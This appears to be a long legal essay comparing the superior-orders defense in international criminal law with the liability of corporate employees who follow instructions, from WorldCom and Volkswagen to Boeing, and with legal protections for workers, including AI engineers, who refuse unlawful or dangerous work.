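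Gaeta's position on custom looks the weaker of the two. The texts she relied on were written for particular tribunals, mostly to try leaders, while the courts that tried ordinary soldiers generally asked what the soldiers knew or should have known. A large study of customary law by Jean-Marie Henckaerts and Louise Doswald-Beck (2005), which *Obeying Restraints* cites, found that practice ignoring the soldier's knowledge was "not sufficiently widespread and uniform" to make a rule. This suggests that governments were free to choose whether to allow the defense, though it does not show that custom requires it.

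Garraway thinks that Erdemović's case would have come out the same way under Article 33, because the order was manifestly illegal and Erdemović knew it. He is right about the defense of superior orders. But Article 31 also allows a defense of duress, which would have given Erdemović a chance of acquittal that the Yugoslavia tribunal denied him, so for a subordinate in his position the rule on duress matters far more than the rule on orders.

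Excluding crimes against humanity from the defense is harder to justify in principle. Langmack gives the example of an order to detain people in violation of fundamental rules of international law, which can be a crime against humanity. A guard may need considerable factual and legal knowledge to recognize the crime, but Article 33 treats its illegality as manifest anyway. However, a crime against humanity must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and in practice few people who know about such an attack will honestly think their own part in it is lawful.

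### The court's first ruling

The International Criminal Court first discussed Article 33 in a judgment in June 2024. The defendant, Al Hassan, had been a leading figure in the Islamic police in Timbuktu after the armed group Ansar Dine seized the city in 2012 and tried to impose its version of Islamic law. Witnesses said he could give orders and police officers carried them out, according to Reuters' *ICC convicts Mali Islamist for Timbuktu atrocities* (2024). The court convicted him, by a majority, of war crimes and crimes against humanity.

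The judges addressed superior orders on page 815 of an 822-page judgment. They thought they could have dismissed the plea solely because the defense had offered so little support for it, but they interpreted the article anyway. Because their interpretation was not necessary to the result, later judges can more easily depart from it.

The judges' application of Article 33 to Al Hassan implied that a body other than a state can create a legal obligation to obey. Some commentators had thought that only a state official's orders could do this. Langmack agrees with the judges. Ansar Dine had courts and a police force and punished people severely under its own rules. Whether international lawyers recognize those rules makes no difference to someone inside such a hierarchy. This reading bases the duty to obey on actual authority backed by punishment.

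Langmack objects strongly to the judges' ruling that the plea covers people who commit a crime but not those who assist or contribute to one. The judges relied on the word "committed" in Article 33. Langmack replies that through much of the drafting the text referred to a person's "conduct" or to people who "acted" on orders. The word changed late, and nobody recorded a reason, which would be strange if delegates had meant to deny the defense to every accessory.

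He also shows that the narrow reading does not work elsewhere in the statute. Judges may issue an arrest warrant only if there are reasonable grounds to believe that a person "committed" a crime. If that word excludes accessories, the court either can never order their arrest or can order it without any grounds. A suspect's right to remain silent depends on the same word, and nobody thinks that accessories lack this right.

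Langmack's point about fairness is even stronger. A soldier who organizes transport from a distant command center has the same duty to obey as the soldier who fires, and he usually knows less about what will happen at the destination. If the defense exists because soldiers can be uncertain about an order, he has the better claim to it. A helper who does not know the facts of the crime lacks the mental element and needs no excuse, but one who knows what his transport is for and reasonably believes it is legal still needs the defense.

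The judges also held that an order to commit a war crime is always manifestly unlawful if the same act is a crime against humanity. Langmack finds this tempting, since soldiers do not sort their acts into legal categories before carrying them out, but thinks it gives too much weight to a sentence that diplomats added to win over their opponents. Several governments had insisted at Rome that the defense should be available for all war crimes.

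It is uncertain how far later judges will follow the ruling. The legal scholar Lucy Gaynor writes that the three judges never fully agreed, and that when two of them did, their reasons differed (Gaynor, in *Is the ICC Al Hassan judgement a mess or the future?*). Armed Groups and International Law's *Al Hassan Symposium* (2025) notes that Judge Antoine Kesia-Mbe Mindua also interpreted duress quite differently from his two colleagues and from the court's earlier decisions.

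### The American dispute over illegal orders

The United States has not joined the court, and its troops are subject to the standard that American judges upheld in Calley's case. In 2025 the duty to refuse illegal orders became a matter of open political conflict.

On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was carrying drugs. They then struck it again and killed two people who had survived the first attack. Strikes on other boats followed. In November, six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or intelligence agencies, released a video telling service members they could refuse illegal orders. President Trump accused them of sedition.

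The lawmakers' advice reflected existing law. American courts-martial had long before convicted soldiers, including William Calley, for obeying plainly illegal orders. Critics objected that the lawmakers had not said which orders they meant and might encourage troops to refuse lawful ones, which a court-martial could punish. The advice was also too general to be much help to a soldier unsure whether an order was legal.

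The boat strikes include a doubtful case and a much clearer one. The administration said the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, but many legal experts disagreed. A junior operator cannot easily settle that question, particularly if government lawyers have approved the operation. His position is a little like that of Karl Neumann, the submarine commander whom the Leipzig judges acquitted because he believed his government's claims about hospital ships. The lawyers' approval does not make the strikes lawful, but it could help excuse the people who carried them out.

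If the two survivors were shipwrecked and no longer fighting, an order to kill them would match the Pentagon manual's example of a clearly illegal order. The administration maintained that the second strike, which killed them, was lawful. The liability of someone who carried it out would depend largely on what he could see and what he had been told about the two people in the water.

The government took legal action against the lawmakers. In January 2026 the Pentagon censured one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, and began proceedings that could reduce his rank and pension. In February a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the six, and a federal judge, Richard Leon, temporarily blocked the Pentagon from punishing Kelly. Leon based his decision on freedom of speech, so he did not have to decide whether any of the orders had been illegal.

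## How courts have treated employees who followed company instructions, 1943 to 2025

Ordinary law has no special defense of superior orders for company employees. Civil courts in the United States apply agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, and criminal courts apply the same statutes to employees as to anyone else. These courts reached a result similar to that of war crimes law without borrowing from it.

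### The employee's own liability

If a manager tells a delivery driver to take out a van that both know has failing brakes, and the driver knocks down a cyclist, the driver is liable along with the company. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Agent’s Personal Liability for Torts and Contracts; Termination of Agency* explains that an employee remains liable for a tort (a civil wrong such as negligent injury) that his employer directs him to commit. The only exceptions it lists are insanity, involuntary intoxication and extreme duress.

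The instruction does affect who finally pays, because an employee who acted without authorization must reimburse the employer for any damages it had to pay, while one who followed instructions owes the employer nothing.

Employees still sometimes argue that their employer's liability replaces their own. In a New York case summarized in the New York Appellate Digest (2026), a customer said a facial treatment had injured her, and the employee who gave it asked the judges to dismiss the customer's claim against her. The judges refused, quoting the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. The Restatement treats the employer's liability as "ordinarily immaterial" to the employee's and justifies this as a way to encourage individuals to act responsibly.

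Under this rule, an employee is liable only if she committed a wrong herself, which usually means breaching a duty she owed to the injured person. Claimants also tend to pursue the company, because it has more money.

### Officers who could have prevented the violation

A separate American doctrine makes some senior people criminally liable for violations they did not know about. Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which repackaged drugs made by other firms. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs, and did not have to prove that he knew anything was wrong with them. The U.S. Supreme Court (1943) upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It ruled that everyone with "a responsible share in the furtherance of the transaction" commits the offense, according to a case summary by UNODC, the United Nations crime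 office. The majority reasoned that company officers could at least find out about such dangers, while the public could not. It declined to say which employees had a responsible share.

The justices were more specific in 1975, in the case of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets. Inspectors had found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse. Acme had about 36,000 employees, and Park said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates," according to a case summary from the US Food and Drug Administration. But the agency had written to him in 1970 about similar conditions in the Philadelphia warehouse, and he conceded that largely the same people were in charge of both.

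The U.S. Supreme Court restored Park's conviction, which an appeal court had overturned. The prosecution had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. He could have argued in his defense that he was powerless to prevent the violation. His fine was only $250, which makes it easier to accept a conviction without proof that he knew of the violation.

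The responsible corporate officer doctrine is roughly the reverse of the superior orders defense. Park tried to shift responsibility to his staff, but the justices held him responsible. A warehouse worker with no say over sanitation would be safe from this kind of charge. The British judge advocate had reasoned similarly when he advised that Joachim Drosihn was not guilty if he could not have influenced the supply of Zyklon B.

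But the doctrine protects a powerless employee only from being convicted without proof that she knew about the crime. If she knowingly helps commit one, prosecutors can charge her in the ordinary way, and her lack of authority is at most a reason for a lighter sentence.

### The accountants at WorldCom

Betty Vinson and Troy Normand were accountants at WorldCom, a Mississippi telecommunications company that went bankrupt in 2002 after an $11 billion fraud. According to a civil complaint by the SEC, the American securities regulator, senior managers saw in October 2000 that profits would fall short of analysts' forecasts and told the controller and his staff to reduce the recorded cost of using other companies' networks. Vinson and Normand received the instruction through their supervisor, Buford Yates.

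They had false entries made in the books to use up reserves that the company had set aside for future bills, which raised reported profit for one quarter by about $828 million. When senior managers decided that drawing further on the reserves might alert the auditors, they had the staff record ordinary running costs as long-term assets instead. That inflated profits by about $3.8 billion over the next five quarters. Normand asked a colleague to adjust the property records to match, saying that senior management had ordered the entries.

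Vinson had known something was wrong. According to CBS News' *WorldCom Accountant Gets Jail Time*, she drafted a resignation letter in 2000 and took her concerns to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, but stayed. "I felt like if I didn't make the entries, I wouldn't be working there," she testified at the trial of Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive. Asked how she chose which accounts to alter, she said she "just really pulled some out of the air."

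Both accountants pleaded guilty to one count of securities fraud and one of conspiracy, and neither used the pressure as a defense to the charges. Each faced a maximum sentence of roughly 14 years, according to Fox News. Their lawyer asked for probation for both, and in Vinson's case he argued that Ebbers and Sullivan had pressed her to make the entries and then "lulled her into believing that all was well."

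In August 2005 Judge Barbara Jones sentenced Vinson to five months in prison and five months of home detention. Jones accepted that Vinson was among the least culpable members of the conspiracy, but said that a refusal from her might have stopped the fraud at an early stage.

If Vinson had refused, WorldCom could easily have found another accountant, but it would have had to tell that person the secret, and Vinson would have left knowing it. This weakens the argument that somebody else would have done the job. The Leipzig judges had made a similar point about the officers of U-86, whose commander could not hide what he had done without their help. When a crime depends on concealment, a junior employee may have more power to stop it than her rank suggests, although Jones said only that a refusal might have worked.

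Normand received three years' probation. The prosecutor told Jones that Normand was "at the very bottom" of the group and had been the first to say "that's enough." Vinson, by contrast, had put "her own independent thought" into how to falsify the figures. The IG Farben tribunal had used a defendant's initiative to decide whether he was guilty. In this case both accountants were guilty, and initiative helped determine which of them went to prison.

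The other WorldCom sentences, listed in Light Reading's *WorldCom's Sullivan Gets Five Years*, were mostly longer for higher-ranking defendants. Ebbers received 25 years, Sullivan five, and Yates and the controller, David Myers, a year and a day each. But Sullivan was the government's most important witness against Ebbers, which probably explains much of the gap between their sentences. Vinson had cooperated too, so it is hard to tell how much of the leniency she received was for following instructions.

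### The engineer and the manager at Volkswagen

From 2006 to 2015 Volkswagen deceived American regulators about the exhaust from its "clean diesel" cars. The cars contained a defeat device, software that recognized an official emissions test and kept the pollution controls fully working only during the test. *How VW Paid $25 Billion for ‘Dieselgate’ — and Got Off Easy* (Parloff, 2018) reports that the company at first blamed a group of rogue engineers but gradually backed away from this claim. Prosecutors eventually identified more than 40 people involved.

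James Liang was an engineer with no supervisory role. He and his colleagues had realized they could not design a diesel engine that met American emissions limits. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*, Volkswagen then "tasked Liang with making the defeat device work" by programming it to detect the driving patterns of the American tests. He later helped mislead regulators who had begun asking why the cars polluted so much more on the road than in the tests.

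Liang pleaded guilty to conspiracy and cooperated with the investigation. Prosecutors asked for up to three years in prison and a $20,000 fine, according to DW's *Detroit court* (2017). In August 2017 Judge Sean Cox sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000, even after taking his cooperation into account.

Oliver Schmidt, a mid-level manager who had been the company's main contact with American environmental regulators, had more explicit instructions. He said he learned of the cheating only in June 2015, though he had suspected it since 2013. By then regulators were refusing to approve the company's 2016 diesels. On 27 July 2015 Schmidt and a colleague briefed senior managers, including the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. Schmidt's lawyer and the prosecutors said the briefing covered the cheating. Winterkorn denied having known about it.

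According to Schmidt's sentencing memo, as Parloff reports it, Winterkorn then told Schmidt to seek an informal meeting with a senior official at the California Air Resources Board. At least four other senior people approved the "storyline" he would use, and he "was instructed not to disclose the defeat device." In August he flew to Michigan and lied to two officials from the agency. Later that month another Volkswagen engineer disobeyed instructions and confessed to the same agency.

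Schmidt pleaded guilty. He wrote to the judge that he felt "misused by my own company," according to Autocar's *Dieselgate*, and his lawyer asked for no more than 40 months, the term Liang had received. In December 2017, Cox sentenced him to seven years and fined him $400,000. *A Volkswagen Executive Got a 7-Year Sentence in the Diesel Emissions Cheating* (Davies, 2017) describes this as the maximum under the plea deal.

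Cox said his job sometimes required him to imprison "good people just making very, very bad decisions." But he called Schmidt a key conspirator who had seen the crisis as his "opportunity to shine," and said he wanted to deter others. The prosecutors had also said that Schmidt helped write the script he was following. Parloff calls him a henchman who was punished in place of people in Germany whom American prosecutors could not reach. If Parloff is right, Schmidt may have received a longer sentence because others gave the orders, which would be hard to justify.

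In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. Claims Journal (2025) names three of them. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel engine development, was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden, the former head of drive electronics, to two years and seven months. Heinz-Jakob Neusser, a former member of the Volkswagen brand's management, received a suspended sentence of one year and three months. The fourth, a former department head, received a suspended sentence of one year and ten months. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports that their lawyers had asked for three acquittals and a warning.

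All four said they were scapegoats, and the presiding judge, Christian Schütz, partly agreed. *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (dpa-AFX, 2025) reports that he described a very hierarchical system in which many people had developed the engines, and said that some people with key roles had not been charged. The court still convicted all four because it found that each had taken part in the fraud from the time he learned of the software. Neusser was the most senior of the four but received the shortest sentence, so rank alone did not decide the punishment.

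The verdicts were not final when the court announced them, and one defense lawyer immediately said he would appeal. According to *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026), the same court opened its last diesel trial in November 2026, against six more former managers and employees.

### A minor role and the fear of losing a job

No defendant in these cases was acquitted because of an instruction, but American sentencing rules give some weight to a subordinate's position. The federal sentencing guidelines assign each crime an offense level, a number that corresponds to a recommended range of months in prison. Judges must calculate the range but do not have to follow it. Under section 3B1.2, the level falls by two for a "minor" participant, by four for a "minimal" one and by three for someone in between. For a first offender at level 20, the recommended range is 33 to 41 months. With the reduction,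 it would be 27 to 33 months for a minor participant and 21 to 27 for a minimal one.

To qualify, a defendant must be substantially less culpable than the average participant in the crime. Judges consider how well she understood the whole scheme, whether she helped plan it, how much authority she had to make decisions, what she did and how much she stood to gain. An employee who carried out someone else's plan for her normal salary has a fairly strong claim on these factors. Under the guidelines, performing an essential task does not rule out the reduction, so a bookkeeper can qualify even if the fraud depended on her entries. But acting under orders is not itself a listed factor, and an employee who improves the plan, as Vinson did, has a weaker claim.

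The guidelines gave less weight to economic pressure. Until late 2025, a policy statement on coercion let judges sentence below the range, but ordinarily only if the defendant had faced a threat of physical injury, substantial damage to property or something similar. It expressly excluded "personal financial difficulties" and economic pressure on a business. An accountant who feared dismissal could hardly have used it. In 1948 the Krupp judges had taken much the same view of the fear of losing a job, though they were deciding guilt as well as punishment.

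In amendments that took effect on 1 November 2025, the US Sentencing Commission deleted this policy statement and nearly all the other provisions for departing from the recommended range. It kept the reductions for playing a minor role and for helping prosecutors. Judges now calculate the range and then consider the general factors in the sentencing statute, which include the circumstances of the crime and the defendant's history. A judge can count the fear of losing a job among those circumstances. The change is smaller than it looks, because judges had been free to consider that fear in this way since 2005, when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory.

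### The acquittal of Mark Forkner

Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX and dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over how much training pilots would need. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the new plane without simulator training. In November 2016 he found that MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically, worked at much lower speeds than he had told the FAA. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." Neither the FAA's training report nor the manuals that airlines gave their pilots mentioned MCAS. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

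In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge based on the conduct of two of its technical pilots. Prosecutors then charged Forkner with fraud for concealing what he had learned. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not kept him informed about the changes to MCAS, and that he was a scapegoat for failures by the company and the regulator. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

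Forkner, the only defendant among these employees who went free, argued that he had not meant to deceive anyone, not that Boeing had told him to lie. The jurors gave no reasons, but his lawyers' claim about the engineers bore directly on the mental element of fraud, since he could not have knowingly concealed what he had not been told. Other people's guilt helps a defendant only if it casts doubt on what he did or knew. The Braunschweig defendants also called themselves scapegoats, but the judges found that they had known about the software.

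All of these employees faced charges for conduct that the law already prohibited, though what the law prohibited sometimes depended on the country. An American court sentenced Schmidt to seven years in prison, partly for lying to Californian officials, but according to Parloff, Germany had no law against lying to regulators. Investigators criticized the design of Boeing's MCAS, which a fault in a single sensor could activate, but prosecutors charged nobody for that design. The case against Forkner concerned only what he had told the FAA and the airlines.

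## Legal protection for employees who refuse unlawful or dangerous work, 1959 to 2026

Betty Vinson testified that she falsified WorldCom's books because she expected to lose her job if she didn't. If the company had fired her for refusing, she could probably have sued it. WorldCom had its headquarters in Mississippi, where the state supreme court had ruled in *McArn v. Allied Bruce-Terminix* (1993) that employees fired for refusing to take part in an illegal act can claim damages. Vinson may never have heard of the ruling, and a lawsuit would have been a poor substitute for her salary. Many American states offer some protection to employees who refuse to commit a crime, but much less to those who refuse work that is dangerous but legal.

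### The exception to at-will employment

Most Americans work under at-will employment, in which either side may end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. In 1959 a California appeal court recognized what lawyers call the public-policy exception to this rule. A state legislative committee had called a Teamsters union official named Petermann to testify, and his superior told him to lie. He told the truth and was fired. The judges held that he could sue, because letting employers fire people for refusing to commit perjury would encourage it.

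The California Supreme Court strengthened the exception in 1980. Gordon Tameny had worked for the oil company Atlantic Richfield for 15 years, and he said it fired him for refusing to join an illegal scheme to control prices at independent filling stations. The justices let him sue for a tort and not only for breach of contract, so a jury could award punitive damages.

Texas adopted a much narrower version in 1985. Michael Hauck, a deckhand for Sabine Pilot Service, said his employer fired him for refusing to pump the boat's bilges into the water, which the Coast Guard had told him was illegal. The company said it fired him for neglecting other duties. The Texas Supreme Court allowed his claim to go to trial, but it limited such claims to employees fired solely for refusing to commit an act that carried criminal penalties. The employee must prove that the refusal was the sole reason, so an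 employer can defeat the claim by showing that it also fired the employee for something else, even something minor.

Some courts rejected the exception altogether. New York's highest court did so in 1983, reasoning that such a change should come from the legislature.

### The doctor who refused a lawful project

Grace Pierce directed medical research on new drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey. In 1975 her team was developing a liquid form of loperamide, a diarrhea drug, for children and elderly people. The formula contained far more saccharin than regulators allowed in a diet drink, and scientists disagreed about whether saccharin caused cancer. The whole team at first opposed using the formula. The others gave in under pressure from management, but Pierce refused to continue because she thought giving the drug to children would violate her Hippocratic oath. The company took her off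 the project, and she resigned over what she saw as a demotion.

In Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp. (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court first recognized a public-policy exception to at-will employment, but ruled against Grace Pierce, a doctor who had objected to working on a drug formula containing saccharin. The court required an employee to identify a "clear mandate of public policy", which could come from legislation, regulations, court decisions or sometimes a professional code of ethics, but not from the employee's own conscience. No law prohibited the formula, and nobody could have tested it on people until the Food and Drug Administration had reviewed the plan. The majority considered the dispute a disagreement between doctors and feared "chaos" if any one of them could decide whether research should continue. Justice Morris Pashman dissented because he thought medical ethics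 gave Pierce enough of a case for a trial.

Regulators had yet to review the drug, which was important to the majority's reasoning. The agency could have stopped the trial, so Pierce's refusal was not the last safeguard for the children. The ruling is harder to apply to a product that no agency has to approve before people use it.

New Jersey's legislature responded to such cases in 1986 with the Conscientious Employee Protection Act. The act protects employees who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe is illegal, or incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety or the environment. Pierce might not have won even under this law, because she would still have needed to identify such a mandate.

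### Danger to the worker

American law gives employees one well-established right to refuse dangerous work without showing that it is illegal. In June 1974 a maintenance worker at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio fell to his death through a wire screen that hung about 20 feet above the floor to catch falling parts. Less than two weeks later, a foreman ordered two other workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, onto the screen. They refused, and the foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift. The company also reprimanded them in writing.

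A Labor Department regulation forbade employers to punish workers for refusing dangerous work, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in 1980. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that the job puts him in real danger of death or serious injury and that he has no reasonable alternative to refusing. There must also be too little time to get help from an inspector, and he must have asked his employer to remove the danger if he could. These conditions are much like those for duress, except that the threat comes from the work. The justices noted that the employer need not pay him for the work he refuses and may discipline him if his fear was unreasonable.

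The federal rule covers only danger to the worker who refuses. California's is somewhat wider, since the statute also covers hazards to fellow employees. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, notes that companies there must not dismiss people for refusing work that violates safety standards. Neither rule protects an engineer who thinks a model could help a stranger make a pathogen, because the people in danger are outside the workplace and she is at risk only as a member of the public.

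### Reporting and refusing

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter objecting that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Legislators have since written laws and bills specifically for AI companies, but these deal almost entirely with reporting.

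An employee can report a dangerous or unlawful plan and still carry it out, or refuse to take part and tell nobody except her manager. California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, covers reporting and refusing in separate provisions, as Advocate Magazine's *Protecting whistleblowers* explains. The section, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. Subdivision (c) protects those who refuse to take part in an activity "that would result in a violation" of a law or regulation.

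California's AI safety law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A "covered employee" may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety even if the company has broken no law. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control.

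SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, says that this could mean most people whose work relates to safety or only a small specialist team, and that a court may have to decide. The law leaves out contractors, who often test models for dangerous abilities. An earlier version of the bill included them, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. Employees outside this definition may still report violations of SB 53 under the general law.

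The whistleblower section of SB 53 (FindLaw, 2026) forbids retaliation for disclosing information but does not mention refusing work. It leaves section 1102.5 in force, so California employees can still refuse to break the law. But SB 53 gives them no new right to refuse legal work, even if they think it is dangerous.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. It puts safety duties on developers of the most advanced models. An early version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have protected employees who disclosed an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. It would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk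 and disclosed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed these protections before the final version. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) lists whistleblower protections among the contents of the amendments signed in March 2026, but MultiState's account is more specific and seems more reliable.

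New York's general law is broader than the deleted section, so the loss matters less than it appears to. The legislature passed section 740 of the state's Labor Law in 1984, after the courts had declined to act, and greatly widened it from January 2022. It now covers current and former employees and many independent contractors. They may report or refuse to take part in an activity that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." LawAI notes that a significant danger to even one person can be enough. AI engineers in New York may therefore refuse dangerous but legal work, a right that engineers in California lack.

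From 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the act. The directive covers employees, contractors, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff, and LawAI points out that it also protects family members, which SB 53 does not. It applies only to breaches of law, but the AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. The directive prohibits retaliation for reporting but creates no separate right to refuse. An employee who refuses has to rely on national employment law, which in most member countries requires a valid reason for dismissal. This gives her a better starting point than at-will employment.

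The US has no federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. It has no 50-person threshold. An employee who won her case could get her job back with twice the pay she had lost, and no contract could waive her rights. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress had not enacted them by late August, when Sayidali and colleagues urged it to do so.

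The federal bill does not protect refusal either. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose adding a right to refuse an instruction that an employee reasonably believes would break federal law or a state law on AI. This right would still not cover an instruction that everyone agrees is legal.

### An engineer told to remove a safety check

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works for an AI company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. She maintains a check in the company's release software that blocks any new model until testers have measured how much the model helps with making biological weapons. The test takes four days. A competitor is about to release a similar model, and her manager tells her to remove the check. She refuses, and the company fires her.

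SB 53 requires companies of this size to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the company's framework promises this test before every release, skipping it would break state law, and the engineer has a good claim under subdivision (c). She probably has another under the Tameny ruling. She does not have to be a covered employee or prove that the model could kill 50 people. The company might answer that it planned to run the test another way, in which case removing the check would not have led to a violation.

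If, however, the framework promises only a general review of biological risks, and the engineers added the four-day test on their own initiative, then no law requires the test and the engineer will probably lose. She may be right that removing it is reckless, and her manager's reason may be a bad one, but she is in much the same position as Grace Pierce.

The company also has some control over which of these cases applies. SB 53 lets it change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It could therefore drop the promise first and then order the engineer to remove the check. She would lose her legal right to refuse, though having to justify the change publicly may deter the company.

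The engineer can also lose her case if she is mistaken about the law. An employee who reports a violation needs only reasonable cause to believe that it happened. Subdivision (c) has no such wording, and in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) a California appeal court required an employee who had refused an instruction to show that obeying it would actually have led to a violation. If the engineer misreads an ambiguous framework, she may therefore lose even if her reading was reasonable. A soldier who wrongly refuses a lawful order runs a similar risk. The amendment that Gitau and colleagues propose would remove this risk for the engineer.

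She might do better to report the danger before refusing. If she is a covered employee and reasonably believes that removing the check creates a catastrophic risk, the company may not fire her for reporting it to a manager with authority over her or to the state attorney general. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. But refusing a lawful instruction could well be such a reason. The safest course for her job may therefore be to report the danger and then remove the check, even though the law is meant to promote safety.

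Her protection depends as much on where she works as on the framework. In the company's New York office, she could argue under section 740 that she reasonably believed removing the check posed a substantial and specific danger to the public, whether or not any law required the check. In Texas she would probably lose even if the framework promised the test, because SB 53 carries civil penalties and the Sabine Pilot rule covers only refusals to commit crimes.

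### How broad a right to refuse should be

Employers have serious reasons to oppose a general right to refuse dangerous work. Experts disagree about the risks of AI far more than they did about saccharin, and judges and juries are poorly equipped to decide who is right. An employee facing dismissal for poor work could protect herself by raising a safety objection as a pretext. The company is also accountable to regulators, customers and shareholders for its decisions, while an engineer who refuses work doesn't have to answer to anyone for losses caused by a delay.

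AI companies have a further reason, which Ortho did not have, to oppose protecting every employee who refuses work out of a sincere belief that it is dangerous. Some of their own staff and leaders believe that the technology as a whole could cause a catastrophe. If such a belief were enough to protect a refusal, an engineer could refuse almost any work that makes a model more capable and still keep her job. Her employer could reasonably tell her that she should not have taken the job.

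These are good arguments against protecting every sincere objection, but they are weaker against New York's standard. The danger has to be "specific", so a general fear about AI is not enough. A court has to decide only whether the employee's belief was reasonable, not which expert was right. Judges already do this when an employee reports a violation. False claims are a problem for every whistleblower law, and the company can answer them with evidence that the employee's work was poor before she objected.

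A right to refuse also doesn't let an employee stop the project. Whirlpool could send someone else who was willing onto the screen, and Ortho could give Pierce's work to another doctor. The company in the example can ask a different engineer to remove the check. It loses some time and may have to explain to the second engineer why the first one refused. This burden is much smaller than the chaos the New Jersey justices feared, but it could be heavy if only one or two people understand the system, or if many employees refuse together.

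Neither resigning nor reporting the danger under the new laws is a full substitute for a right to refuse, though employers can argue that an employee who objects is free to do both. An employee who resigns avoids the work but loses the job that a right to refuse would protect. Reporting may not prevent the harm in time. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the emergency office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change its behavior.

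The case for protecting refusal is strongest for narrow instructions like the one to remove the check, where the employee can name the safeguard, the harm it prevents and what she has declined to do, and weakest for someone who objects to the company's whole purpose. A law could therefore protect refusals of particular tasks, let the employer reassign the work, and require the employee to object internally first if there is time. New York's section 740 gives employees a broader right than California's law does, but it is not yet clear how New York courts will apply "substantial and specific danger" to a model whose harm is uncertain.

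## Whether the reasons for leniency toward soldiers apply to employees

An engineer who refuses to remove a safety check may lose her job, but a soldier may go to prison either for refusing an order or for obeying one that was criminal. This predicament, often called the soldier's dilemma, was one of the main arguments for keeping a defense of superior orders in the Rome Statute. Supporters of leniency also argue that armies depend on discipline, that soldiers must act fast on little information, that training makes obedience automatic, and that a soldier cannot resign.

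Most of these reasons concern either the hardship the subordinate would have faced for refusing or what he could have known. The philosopher David Estlund suggests in *The Weight of Authority in War* (2025) that an order can excuse someone only in these ways, because a command "itself does not impose any obstacle, cost, or burden for disobeying." An employee who asks for the same leniency therefore has to show that she would have faced great hardship for refusing or that she was not to blame for her ignorance.

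### What refusing costs

Soldiers can be prosecuted for disobeying lawful orders, but no engineer will be prosecuted for declining to write code. *Defending the Indefensible* explains that an Australian soldier who disobeys a lawful command commits an offense under the Defence Force Discipline Act, and American military law has similar offenses.

A dismissed employee may still lose her health insurance, shares she has not yet earned and, if she is a foreigner, her right to stay in the country. A judge might reasonably consider such losses when choosing a sentence. But the Krupp judges held that people could not protect their jobs at the expense of forced laborers, and the same reasoning applies to anyone who knowingly helps to cause grave harm today.

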